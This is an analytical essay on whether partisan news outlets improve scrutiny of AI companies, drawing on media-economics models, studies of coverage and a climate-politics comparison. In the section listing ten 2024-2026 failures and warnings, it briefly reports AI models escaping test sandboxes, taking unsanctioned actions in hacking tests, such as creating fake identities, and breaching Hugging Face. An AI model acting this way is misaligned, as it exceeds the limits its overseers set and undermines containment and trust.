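Suppose readers' beliefs about an AI company are evenly distributed from −1 (safe) to 1 (reckless), and new evidence comes in at 1. A single paper aims at the middle of its readership and reports 0.5, understating the evidence. Two competing papers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, and report −0.25 and 1.25. They aim beyond their most extreme readers because they compete less on price when they differ more. In this case, the hostile paper's readers get closer to the truth than they would with a single paper, but the friendly paper's readers get much further from it. Averaged over all readers and all possible evidence, competition increases slant.

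The benefit goes to people who read both papers, whom Mullainathan and Shleifer call conscientious readers. They assume that papers slant by leaving facts out, not by inventing them, so a friendly paper and a hostile one together print everything. In their example, the affair between President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, left-wing outlets published whatever excused him and right-wing outlets published whatever pointed to his guilt, so a careful reader could get a fairly complete picture. If both papers lean the same way, though, someone who reads both learns nothing more than someone who reads only the less slanted one.

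Diversity among readers therefore matters more than the number of newspapers. When readers all share a belief, competing newspapers all slant towards it. Every outlet might omit an AI company's failures if people in both parties admired it, or the facts in its favour if they all saw it as a villain. Polarization would help the conscientious reader only where it divided readers over the company.

The model covers how newspapers report facts, not how they find them, because it assumes they all receive the same facts. If a company has kept a failed safety test secret, comparing ten newspapers will not reveal it. The conscientious reader is also hypothetical. Ordinary readers in the model buy one newspaper and end up with beliefs closer to its slant. Scrutiny might still work with very few conscientious readers if they included the staff of a regulator or a congressional committee, whose job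 gives them a reason to read both sides. But voters who heard only one side would then have trouble understanding why officials had acted.

Readers may also reward slant even when all they want is accuracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed this in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), where readers cannot observe an outlet's quality, so they judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader is 90 percent sure an AI company is safe, and thinks an outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or useless (right half the time). If the outlet reports that the company is unsafe, he should lower his estimate that the outlet is excellent from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If it reports that the company is safe, he should raise that estimate to about 64 percent. An outlet that cares about its reputation with him therefore has a reason to tell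 him what he already believes.

The temptation to tell readers what they expect weakens when they will soon learn the truth from another source, because an outlet that got the story wrong then looks incompetent. Competition can help by making it more likely that someone exposes the mistake. With AI companies, this check works better for some questions than others. An admission like OpenAI's over the Hugging Face breach settles who was responsible and shows which outlets guessed wrong. A dispute about whether a company's safety tests are good enough may never be settled so clearly, so outlets on each side can keep telling their readers what they expect.

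### The price of silence

Rival outlets could also help scrutiny by being hard to silence. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a politician who bribes the media to hide bad news. The bribe could be cash, as in Peru under President Alberto Fujimori, or a subtler favour, such as a regulation that helps the outlet's owner.

There are n outlets, and all of them hold the same proof that the politician is bad. Those that publish it share an audience worth a in total, so each gets only a small share if they all publish. But if all the others have agreed to keep quiet, the last outlet can publish alone and take the whole audience. The politician must therefore give every outlet a benefit worth at least a. If a benefit worth 1 to an outlet costs her τ, silencing them all costs n × τ × a, and she does it only if staying in office is worth at least that much to her.

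The same model can be applied to an AI company instead of the politician, with advertising, exclusive interviews or payments for the use of articles as the bribes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hiding a failure is worth 35 to the company, the audience for the story is worth 10, and τ is 1. The company will pay to silence three outlets, which costs 30, but not four, which costs 40. Besley and Prat assume that outlets care only about money, but the model can also include partisan ones. If one of the three outlets places an extra value of 10 on hurting the company, silencing it costs 20, the total rises to 40, and the story comes out. If one is instead an ally that would lose 10 by hurting the company, it stays quiet without payment and the total falls to 20. Partisanship can therefore help the public learn of the failure, but only if at least one outlet is hostile to the company.

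Besley and Prat offer some real-world evidence, though it is about governments. Across 88 countries, heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest outlets controlled more than 75 percent of the newspaper market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse where ownership was concentrated. Besley and Prat caution that such comparisons cannot show what caused what, and a long-serving leader may well be the reason few owners are left.

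Having more outlets does not always make it more expensive to bribe the press into silence. *Corruption via media capture* finds that two outlets can be cheaper to bribe than one if each has trouble exposing corruption without the other. This could apply to a complicated AI failure if one newsroom has the leaked log and another has access to the engineer who can explain it. Besley and Prat themselves show that when outlets choose how much to invest in reporting, the politician buys off the few with the best reporters. The public then learns only of failures that are easy enough for weaker outlets to find.

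The basic model also assumes that one report informs every voter. Where people trust only their own side's outlets, a company that depends on one party's protection may need to silence only the outlets that party's voters follow. A company can also keep the evidence from reaching any outlet, which is cheaper than buying silence. Extra outlets then help only if one of them finds a source inside the company.

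### Detection and follow-through with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how hostility, friendship and official action combine. An AI company has a serious failure, and two outlets investigate it independently. The probability of finding the failure is 0.3 for a neutral outlet, 0.5 for a hostile one because it tries harder, and 0.05 for a friendly one because it hardly tries.

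Two neutral outlets both miss the failure with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one finds it with probability 0.51. One hostile outlet and one friendly outlet both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so at least one finds it with probability 0.525. The hostile outlet's extra effort only slightly outweighs the friendly outlet's neglect.

Suppose officials follow through with probability 0.4 in the neutral case, so the company faces a consequence with probability 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204. In the polarized case, follow-through depends on who has to act. If both parties must agree, as they normally must to pass a federal law, assume the chance of follow-through falls to 0.1. The probability of a consequence is then 0.525 × 0.1 = 0.0525, about a quarter of the neutral figure. If one party can act alone, as when a state attorney general sues, assume the chance rises to 0.5 because the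 attorney general has a political motive to take the case. The probability of a consequence is then 0.525 × 0.5 = 0.2625, which is higher than the neutral figure.

The polarized case breaks even with the neutral one when its follow-through is 0.204 / 0.525, or about 0.39. This is close to the neutral follow-through of 0.4 because detection hardly differs between the two cases. The table gives the break-even point for other pairs of outlets.

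| The two outlets | Chance that at least one finds the failure | Follow-through needed to match the neutral pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| One hostile, one friendly | 0.525 | 0.39 |
| Both hostile | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Both friendly | 0.0975 | Impossible, since it would exceed 1 |

Detection here depends far more on whether the outlets are friendly or hostile to the company than on how polarized they are. Two hostile outlets find the failure nearly eight times as often as two friendly ones. If a third of companies faced two hostile outlets, a third faced two friendly ones and a third faced one of each, the average probability of detection would be about 0.46, slightly lower than with neutral outlets. A company that wanted to avoid exposure would do better to make friends in both parties than to become one party's favourite.

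### False accusations

Now suppose that some accusations are false. In this example, 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious failure and 900 do not. A neutral outlet wrongly accuses 2 percent of the innocent companies, and a hostile outlet wrongly accuses 10 percent. If each outlet examines all 1,000 companies, the neutral outlet makes 30 true accusations and 18 false ones, so 62.5 percent of its accusations are true. The hostile outlet makes 50 true accusations and 90 false ones, so 35.7 percent of its accusations are true.

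The hostile outlet has still exposed 20 more real failures. Whether that helps depends on how easily officials can check the charges. If they can demand a company's internal logs and settle each case in a day, the 72 extra false charges are a nuisance. If they have time for only 48 cases and cannot tell in advance which charges are true, they will find 30 real failures from the neutral outlet's list and about 17 from the hostile outlet's. Companies would then face fewer consequences even though the hostile outlet exposed more failures, and this could happen without any official protecting a political friend.

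An accusation from an ally is rare but more believable. If a friendly outlet finds 5 of the 100 real failures and wrongly accuses only 0.1 percent of innocent companies, about 85 percent of its accusations are true. A voter who knows nothing else about an accusation would be right to take it more seriously from a company's friends than from its enemies. Accusations from enemies still deserve some attention, since one from the hostile outlet raises the chance that a company has a failure from 10 percent to nearly 36 percent.

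The calculation treats the two outlets' searches as independent, but reporters often chase the same leak. If both neutral outlets found exactly the same failures, their joint detection rate would fall from 0.51 to 0.3. The rate for the hostile and friendly pair could not fall below 0.5, because the hostile outlet reaches that rate alone. Overlap therefore favours the polarized pair. The comparison also counts every failure equally, although a hostile outlet might spend its effort on minor but embarrassing ones. It ignores delay and any attempt by the company to buy silence.

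The company in the example also does not change its behaviour, as a real one might if it expected exposure. Besley and Prat allow for this in an extension of their model, in which politicians steal less when the media watch them more closely. They point out that a country without scandals may have either a very independent press or a very obedient one. Similarly, a fall in exposed AI failures could mean that companies had become more careful or that outlets had stopped looking.

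## How left-leaning and right-leaning outlets have covered AI companies

Puglisi and Snyder could measure bias because they started with a list of political scandals and checked how much each newspaper wrote about them. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI companies. Content studies of AI news collect articles that mention AI and record which risks the articles discuss or how positive their language is. Many of these articles are about the technology in general, so the studies give only indirect evidence of how outlets treat AI companies.

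### Which risks American outlets reported, 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They had links to 178,172 news articles but could download only 31,252, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarized any harmful effects and sorted these into seven kinds of risk. Using an AI company's product to classify news about AI raises a possible conflict of interest, but the researchers checked its sorting against 300 harms they had labelled by hand. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it missed and mislabelled nothing.

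The researchers compared political leanings only for the American articles, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. This sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, all reporting some harm or risk. More than half came from outlets the site rates left-centre, and under 6 percent (about 460 articles) came from outlets it rates right. The table shows how often outlets at the two ends of the scale mentioned four of the seven risks. An article could mention more than one risk.

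| Risk | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-wing ones did, but the two groups wrote about different kinds of discrimination. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might favour leftists because its training data included Wikipedia. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

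Coverage of AI misuse followed the same pattern. Right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread extremist content and help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims about voter fraud.

Each side reported harms that the other largely left out, which gives some support to the view that rivalry exposes more failures. But only Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader, who follows outlets on both sides, would have seen both sets of reports. People who followed only left-leaning outlets would have come away with a different idea of what "biased AI" means than people who followed only right-leaning ones.

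Right-leaning outlets also differed considerably from each other. Those rated right-centre mentioned economic, social and environmental harm in 40.2 percent of their articles, more than any other group, while those rated right mentioned it least. Grouping all conservative outlets together would have hidden this gap, which was wider than the one between left and right.

About 20 percent of the American articles mentioned safety failures or the limits of AI systems, the category closest to the work of frontier AI companies. The share varied with the outlet's political leaning, but Allaham and colleagues found no politicized language in this category. Left-wing outlets tended to write about weak products, such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might wipe out humankind or escape human control. So until late 2024, at least some conservative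 outlets printed the most alarming warnings about AI, and these warnings do not seem to have been partisan.

The percentages show how each group divided its critical coverage among the risks, but not how much critical coverage it published. An outlet with 4 articles about misuse out of 10 critical articles would get the same percentage as one with 400 out of 1,000. The sample also omits articles behind paywalls, and subscriptions pay for much investigative reporting.

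### The tone of AI coverage

Other researchers have measured tone, usually with software that counts emotional words. Paluch (2026) used this method in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* to study 14,752 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 14 American outlets. Using ratings from the company AllSides, he counted 4,094 articles as left-leaning, 3,518 as centrist and 7,140 as right-leaning.

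Tone became slightly more negative in all three groups at about the same rate. The average decline was 0.031 standard deviations a year, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation over the seven years. Paluch had registered his methods and predictions before the main analysis, including that tone would become more positive, so he can hardly have chosen his methods to get this result. He also measured hopeful and fearful words about the future. The balance shifted slightly toward hopeful words, mainly because of centrist outlets.

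Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets may still have differed in how negative they were, since two outlets can become more negative at the same pace and stay as far apart as they started. An earlier study, described in Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI*, did find such a gap. Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere compared liberal-leaning outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with more conservative ones, such as the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*. Their sample had 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021, according to PsyPost, a site that covers psychology research.

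The liberal outlets wrote more negatively about AI, which Yi and her co-authors attribute to those outlets' greater concern that AI would worsen racial, gender and income disparities. Coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd in May 2020, which started a national conversation about social bias. By the time of Allaham and colleagues' study, right-wing outlets had their own complaints about biased AI. The gap in tone may therefore have narrowed, but no study has checked this.

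Paluch also compared coverage in the month before and the month after each of three OpenAI releases. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the trend in tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones. This could be an early sign of partisan division, but the monthly comparisons look unreliable. After the release of GPT-1 in 2018, for example, the trend in centrist outlets changed by 0.258 standard deviations a day, which would require average tone to move by nearly four standard deviations within at least one of the two months. Ordinary coverage hardly ever changes that much, so the figure probably depends on a handful of articles.

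### What a word count can show about scrutiny

Yi and her co-authors used software that calculates an article's tone by subtracting the percentage of negative emotion words from the percentage of positive ones, then converting the difference to a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose one outlet publishes a 500-word article revealing that an AI company hid a failed safety test. The article quotes the company's reassurances at length, so it contains 15 positive words (3%) and 10 negative ones (2%). Before conversion, its score is 3 − 2 = 1. Another outlet publishes a 500-word column about how frightening robots are, with 5 positive words (1%) and 20 negative ones (4%), for a score of 1 − 4 = −3. The column is scored as much more critical, although only the article reported a failure.

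Over thousands of articles, many such accidents should cancel out. A steady difference in tone between two groups of outlets therefore probably reflects a real difference in attitude, and editors who dislike AI may be more willing to run a story about an AI company's failure. But an average cannot show whether the negative words describe a company, its critics or the government. It also cannot show whether the outlet uncovered anything or only commented on others' findings. Paluch cautions that his results describe changes in language, which do not directly measure attitudes.

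Researchers could learn more about scrutiny by looking at where outlets get their facts. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (2025) compares CNN and Fox News on what share of their statements are factual, how often they back those statements with evidence, and what kinds of sources they use, such as officials or experts. The two outlets differed systematically. The study isn't about AI, but the same method could show which outlets repeat an AI company's account and which check it against outside evidence.

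### Industry sources and other countries

The few studies of sources in AI coverage suggest that reporters depend heavily on the industry. In their 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Most articles were about industry concerns such as new products, and more sources came from industry than from any other group. The outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do.

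The right-leaning British outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while the left-leaning ones emphasized ethics and discrimination. This difference may not have lasted, since a later British study by Roe and Perkins, cited by Allaham and colleagues, found no strong polarization in headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

Sources may also influence tone. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was cautious overall but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. If sources do influence tone, an outlet's access to independent experts could matter as much as its politics. Conservative and liberal papers that rely on OpenAI's press office are likely to miss the same failures.

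There is some evidence that the left is more critical of AI in other countries too. *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes Mikyung Chang's study of 584 articles from two South Korean newspapers in the seven months after ChatGPT's release. Two trained coders read each article, which avoids the problems of counting words. The conservative *Chosun Ilbo* mostly presented AI as a source of growth and better health care. The progressive *Hankyoreh* was more likely to write about lost jobs, privacy and misinformation. With only one newspaper on each side, it is hard to tell political differences from the habits of the two newsrooms.

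Before their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) and also found that the risks an outlet covered varied with its politics. In *Recognize the bias?* (2022), Shaikh and Moran analysed 451 articles about facial recognition from 23 American outlets and concluded that partisanship shaped coverage of this particular use of AI too.

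### Coverage since 2025

The comparisons of American outlets end in 2024, and the politics of AI companies has changed since then. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in 2024 in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of corporate reputations. By 2026, Republicans' ratings had risen and Democrats' had fallen sharply. Coverage may have followed this shift in opinion or contributed to it, but no published study seems to compare how left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets covered AI in 2025 and 2026.

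The closest study on this topic covers only one outlet. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, analysed how Fox News has discussed AI risks since ChatGPT's release. She found that Fox presented them mainly as a threat from China, as ideological overreach by the left, and as something individuals must guard against themselves. None of these themes focuses on AI companies. A viewer who thinks China is the main danger may see tough questions for an American company as help for its rivals.

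Hansen did not compare Fox with a liberal outlet, so her study can't show that Fox's coverage is unusual. She also writes openly as a critic of the network's politics. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024), by contrast, argues that writers at both Fox News and the *New York Times* describe AI in a "profoundly paranoid way".

Outlets may also react to whoever is in power. Carroll (2025), in *Media Bias Alert*, compared how CNN and Fox covered executive orders on AI by Presidents Biden and Trump. Fox published warnings that Biden's order could centralize control over technology, but its headline on a Trump order quoted his declaration that the United States would win the AI race. CNN largely adopted the Biden administration's description of its order and was sceptical of Trump's claims about "woke" AI. Carroll, a student of public policy, chose a handful of articles to make his point,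 so they don't show how common the pattern is. If it is common, conservative outlets could become more critical of AI companies under a Democratic president who was friendly to those companies.

Coverage is also uneven between companies. The media-monitoring firm Carma studied 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 countries and regions. Its report, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, found that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Carma did not separate the outlets by politics, but any study of partisan differences in "AI news" will mostly measure attitudes to a few famous companies, and outlets of every kind could overlook a failure at a smaller one.

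### Who first revealed ten failures and warnings

None of these studies records who discovered a failure, so the table below lists ten cases from 2024 to 2026 in which frontier AI models behaved dangerously, or in which companies or people working on them warned that they might. Each case had to have an identifiable first source. Nine come from the news site Axios's 2026 coverage of AI safety, and the tenth is the 2024 staff protest at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

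Many of the warnings came from employees. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who spoke publicly in February about the dangers of AI, some after resigning. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of competing companies petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

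Companies and government testers disclosed most of the failures. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta each reported that models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

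OpenAI also told Axios first that it was slowing the release of its Astra model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's own safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Days later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a report in which Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it was using internally. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains models it does not intend to release, so Model 2's existence was not itself a failure.

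| Date | Failure or warning | Who revealed it first | Did outlets on both sides take it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Staff protest that the law does not protect warnings about risks that are still legal | Employees | Unknown |
| February 2026 | Staff at several companies warn of rising dangers | Employees | Unknown |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Unknown |
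| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff ask for tools to pace AI development | Employees | Unknown |
| By August 2026 | Models escape from test sandboxes | Anthropic and Meta | Unknown |
| By August 2026 | Models take 19 unsanctioned actions in hacking tests | British government testers | Unknown |
| August 2026 | Astra may have reached a critical danger level | OpenAI | Unknown |
| August 2026 | Anthropic reports rising risks and an unreleased Model 2 | Anthropic | Unknown |
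| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning | Employee | Yes |
| November 2026 | Staff fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release | Axios, from insiders | Left yes, right unknown |

"Unknown" means that no source shows which partisan outlets covered a story, not that outlets ignored it. Outlets of both leanings very probably reported the Hugging Face breach, for example, because it was such big news.

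Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the clearest case of a story that both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered. Coxon, a researcher, announced in early September that he was leaving, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive on his departure, that TIME and NBC News ran similar stories, and that Fox interviewed him.

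The Daily Wire's own article attacked Coxon and the outlets that had publicized him. It argued that he had worked at Anthropic only briefly, held no senior role and lacked an impressive technical background. It also criticized the *Journal* for not mentioning his short time there until the tenth paragraph. These are reasonable points, since a newcomer may know less about a company than a long-serving employee. But Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on keeping its models' behaviour in line with human intentions.

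Outlets on both sides covered the story, but their audiences got different messages. Fox viewers could hear Coxon explain his concerns, while Daily Wire readers got reasons to doubt him. Both would count as coverage of the warning in a tally of articles. An analysis based on word counts might classify the Daily Wire article as negative coverage of AI, although it criticized a critic of the industry and the journalists who had quoted him.

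The November story shows how fast a partisan outlet can spread a warning first reported elsewhere. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. About five hours later, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026), published by the left-leaning site Raw Story, repeated the findings and credited Axios. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that by the next day, several Democratic senators had responded by calling for new restrictions. If conservative outlets did ignore the story, their audiences may first have heard of it as a Democratic demand.

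No partisan outlet or politician was the first to reveal any of the ten cases. Employees were the first in four and the AI companies themselves in three. A breach victim, government testers with access to the models, and a reporter with inside sources each revealed one of the other three. This fits the argument that finding a hidden failure depends more on access than on hostility toward the company.

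However, the selection exaggerates the pattern. Axios is a mainstream outlet with good contacts inside the companies, so its coverage would include many disclosures by companies and their staff and few discoveries by small partisan sites. The table also concentrates on dangerous models and leaves out failures that affect ordinary users. In August 2025, for example, the news agency Reuters revealed what Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to say. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok also made antisemitic posts on a public social network, where anyone could see them without a source inside the company.

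Partisan watchdogs can find publicly visible failures themselves. In early 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page run by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that monitors technology companies, reported that Google's and Meta's AI had seemed to defend a CBS presenter's claim linking free speech to genocide. Anyone with an internet connection can test a chatbot for political bias this way, so an investigator may need little more than a strong dislike of the company's supposed politics. The group could not have discovered the 27 June 2026 monitoring alert that OpenAI ignored by asking ChatGPT questions. It would have needed an internal record or an employee willing to talk, and an employee may hesitate to approach an outlet that colleagues and half the public distrust.

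## How party loyalty changed scrutiny of climate science and oil companies

AI has been a prominent political issue for only a few years, too short a time to see what happens once people divide by party over a technical question. Americans have argued about climate change for more than thirty years, and one episode closely resembles an AI company hiding a failed safety test. In 2015, reporters revealed that an oil company's own scientists had understood global warming decades earlier. Officials from one party then pursued the company, while officials from the other pursued the investigators.

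### How climate change became a mark of party

When George H. W. Bush ran for president as a Republican in 1988, he promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Climate change became a Democratic cause only later. An issue like this becomes partisan when prominent politicians take opposite sides, news stories quote them, and supporters adopt their party's position. After that, people judge new evidence partly by who presents it.

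By his own account, Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, dismissed climate change from 1993 to 1999 without looking into the science. He knew only that Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, "was for it, and therefore I was against it". Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) quote this remark in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, and also interviewed Inglis and three other former members of Congress. Inglis later changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax, and lost the 2010 Republican primary by a wide margin.

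Politicians' speeches and news coverage can influence each other. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, finds that what members said about climate change shifted with news stories and outside events. Newspapers also gave politicians a growing role in their climate coverage. In *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020) used software to count how often climate articles mentioned Democrats, Republicans and scientists. The sample was about 62,000 articles from 11 American newspapers, according to the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020). The articles mentioned scientists more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but politicians overtook them in the 2000s. The words used around mentions of Democrats also grew more different from those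 used around mentions of Republicans.

Some of this change was unavoidable, since newspapers have to mention senators when they report a Senate vote on emissions. But it meant that readers increasingly saw the science alongside party labels, while scientists were becoming more certain.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) examined whether these cues changed people's minds. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986, and compared it with a software analysis of news coverage over the same years. Scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, and this was true among Republican voters as well. Merkley and Stecula conclude that many Republicans became sceptical in a backlash against Democrats who urged action, without needing cues from their own leaders.

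Two series can move together without one causing the other. Democrats talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass a law, and the prospect of higher energy bills might by itself have put Republicans off. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment, showing party cues to some of 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They report that the results support a causal effect, but people who do such tasks are not typical voters, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in the country.

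Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many American conservatives doubt the science. Politicians argue much more about global warming than about evolution. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, yet it had no influence on their views about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should not have affected the two views so differently. Tesler also compared different periods, countries and experimental conditions, and found that opinion on global warming varied with how common political cues were.

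The backlash is the most troubling of these findings for scrutiny, because a politician who publicizes a true accusation may make the other party's voters less willing to believe it.

### The same policy with a different sponsor

Van Boven and colleagues tested the effect of a party label directly. In 2014 they asked 1,056 Americans about a plan to make polluters pay for carbon emissions, which they presented as a real proposal in Congress. Some respondents read about a cap-and-trade scheme, an idea backed mostly by Democrats, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Others read about a carbon tax balanced by cuts to other taxes, which some prominent conservatives favoured. The researchers also randomly assigned respondents to read either that House Democrats had proposed the plan and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse.

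Respondents rated their support from −3 to 3. The table gives the averages for both plans together.

| Respondents | When Democrats proposed it | When Republicans proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Gap between them | 1.52 | 0.18 |

Changing the sponsor nearly closed the gap between Democrats and Republicans but hardly changed their combined support, which averaged about 0.7 when Democrats proposed the plan and 0.8 when Republicans did. The sponsor's effect did not depend on the plan's content, and the conservative option did not raise support among Republicans any more than among Democrats.

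The label also affected whether people would email their representative. Among Democratic respondents, 43 percent would write in favour of a Democratic plan and 30 percent in favour of a Republican one. Among Republicans, 30 percent would write in favour of their own party's plan and 22 percent in favour of the other's. Republican members of Congress would therefore hear little support for a Democratic proposal from Republican voters, whose opinions matter most to them.

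People also overestimated how partisan others were. They guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic plan at −0.82, far below the true figure. They guessed that the average Democrat would rate a Republican plan at −0.05, but the real average was 0.85. Van Boven and colleagues argue that people oppose the other side's plan partly because they think everyone in their own party opposes it. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but respondents gave their own opinions and their guesses in the same survey, so some may have assumed that others agreed with them.

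Inglis gave an example of how such a mistake goes uncorrected. He once spoke about climate change at a gathering of House Republicans in Utah, and nobody asked a question. Afterwards, people told him privately that something had to be done. He thought they had kept quiet because they feared that one loud colleague would attack whoever spoke first.

News coverage can add to the misunderstanding even when it is accurate. In the 2014 survey, 71 percent of climate sceptics were Republicans, but only 26 percent of Republicans were sceptics, and 70 percent believed in climate change, although less firmly than Democrats did. When a reporter correctly describes sceptics as mostly Republican, readers may wrongly conclude that most Republicans are sceptics.

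This experiment measured support for a policy, which depends on values as well as facts. Someone might reasonably use a proposal's sponsor as a clue to its details. But an accusation that a company hid its research is true or false regardless of who makes it. To learn whether party loyalty impairs people's judgement of such accusations, researchers have to study how people handle evidence.

### Do people protect their group, or trust different sources?

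*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that Americans who scored higher on tests of science and math were slightly less worried about climate change. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults took a basic science quiz, answered 14 mathematical word problems, and rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. The result is evidence against the common explanation that people doubt climate change because they do not understand the science, since people with higher scores should then have been more worried.

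People's values mattered much more. Kahan and colleagues measured attitudes to social rank on one scale and attitudes to collective control over individuals on another. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept rank and dislike such control, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who hold the opposite values, rated it at 7.4. The first group leans Republican and the second Democratic, but the gap between them was wider than party and ideology alone would predict.

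The two groups were further apart among people who did better on the science and mathematics questions. Higher scores went with slightly more concern about climate change among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap in concern about nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by how a belief affects a person's relationships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls global warming a hoax. Neither can change the climate by believing the right thing, so each does best to agree with the people around them. People who are good with evidence are better at finding reasons to do so. Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning, and it may serve each person well while leaving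 the country unable to agree on a danger that everyone shares.

The study is weak evidence for such a broad idea. A correlation of −0.12 means test scores account for about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern within that group. The survey also recorded people's beliefs but not how they formed them, and Kahan and colleagues call their explanation provisional.

The main objection is that people may be trying to get the facts right but starting from different beliefs. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) point out that experiments often fail to separate party identity from what people already think is true. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath argue that the climate research is equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs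 but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Two voters each think there is a 50 percent chance that an oil company hid its research, and then an attorney general accuses it. Both think he would accuse a guilty company 90 percent of the time. The first thinks he would accuse an innocent one only 10 percent of the time, so she should become 90 percent sure the company is guilty. The second thinks he would accuse an innocent one 60 percent of the time, so he should become only 60 percent sure. If he had started at 20 percent, he should have ended at about 27 percent. Both voters have reasoned correctly, but a poll would show a large gap between their views.

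The explanation affects what could change the second voter's mind. If he only distrusts the accuser, a company memo or confirmation from a politician he trusts should persuade him. If he is protecting his place among his friends, he will look for a reason to dismiss the memo too.

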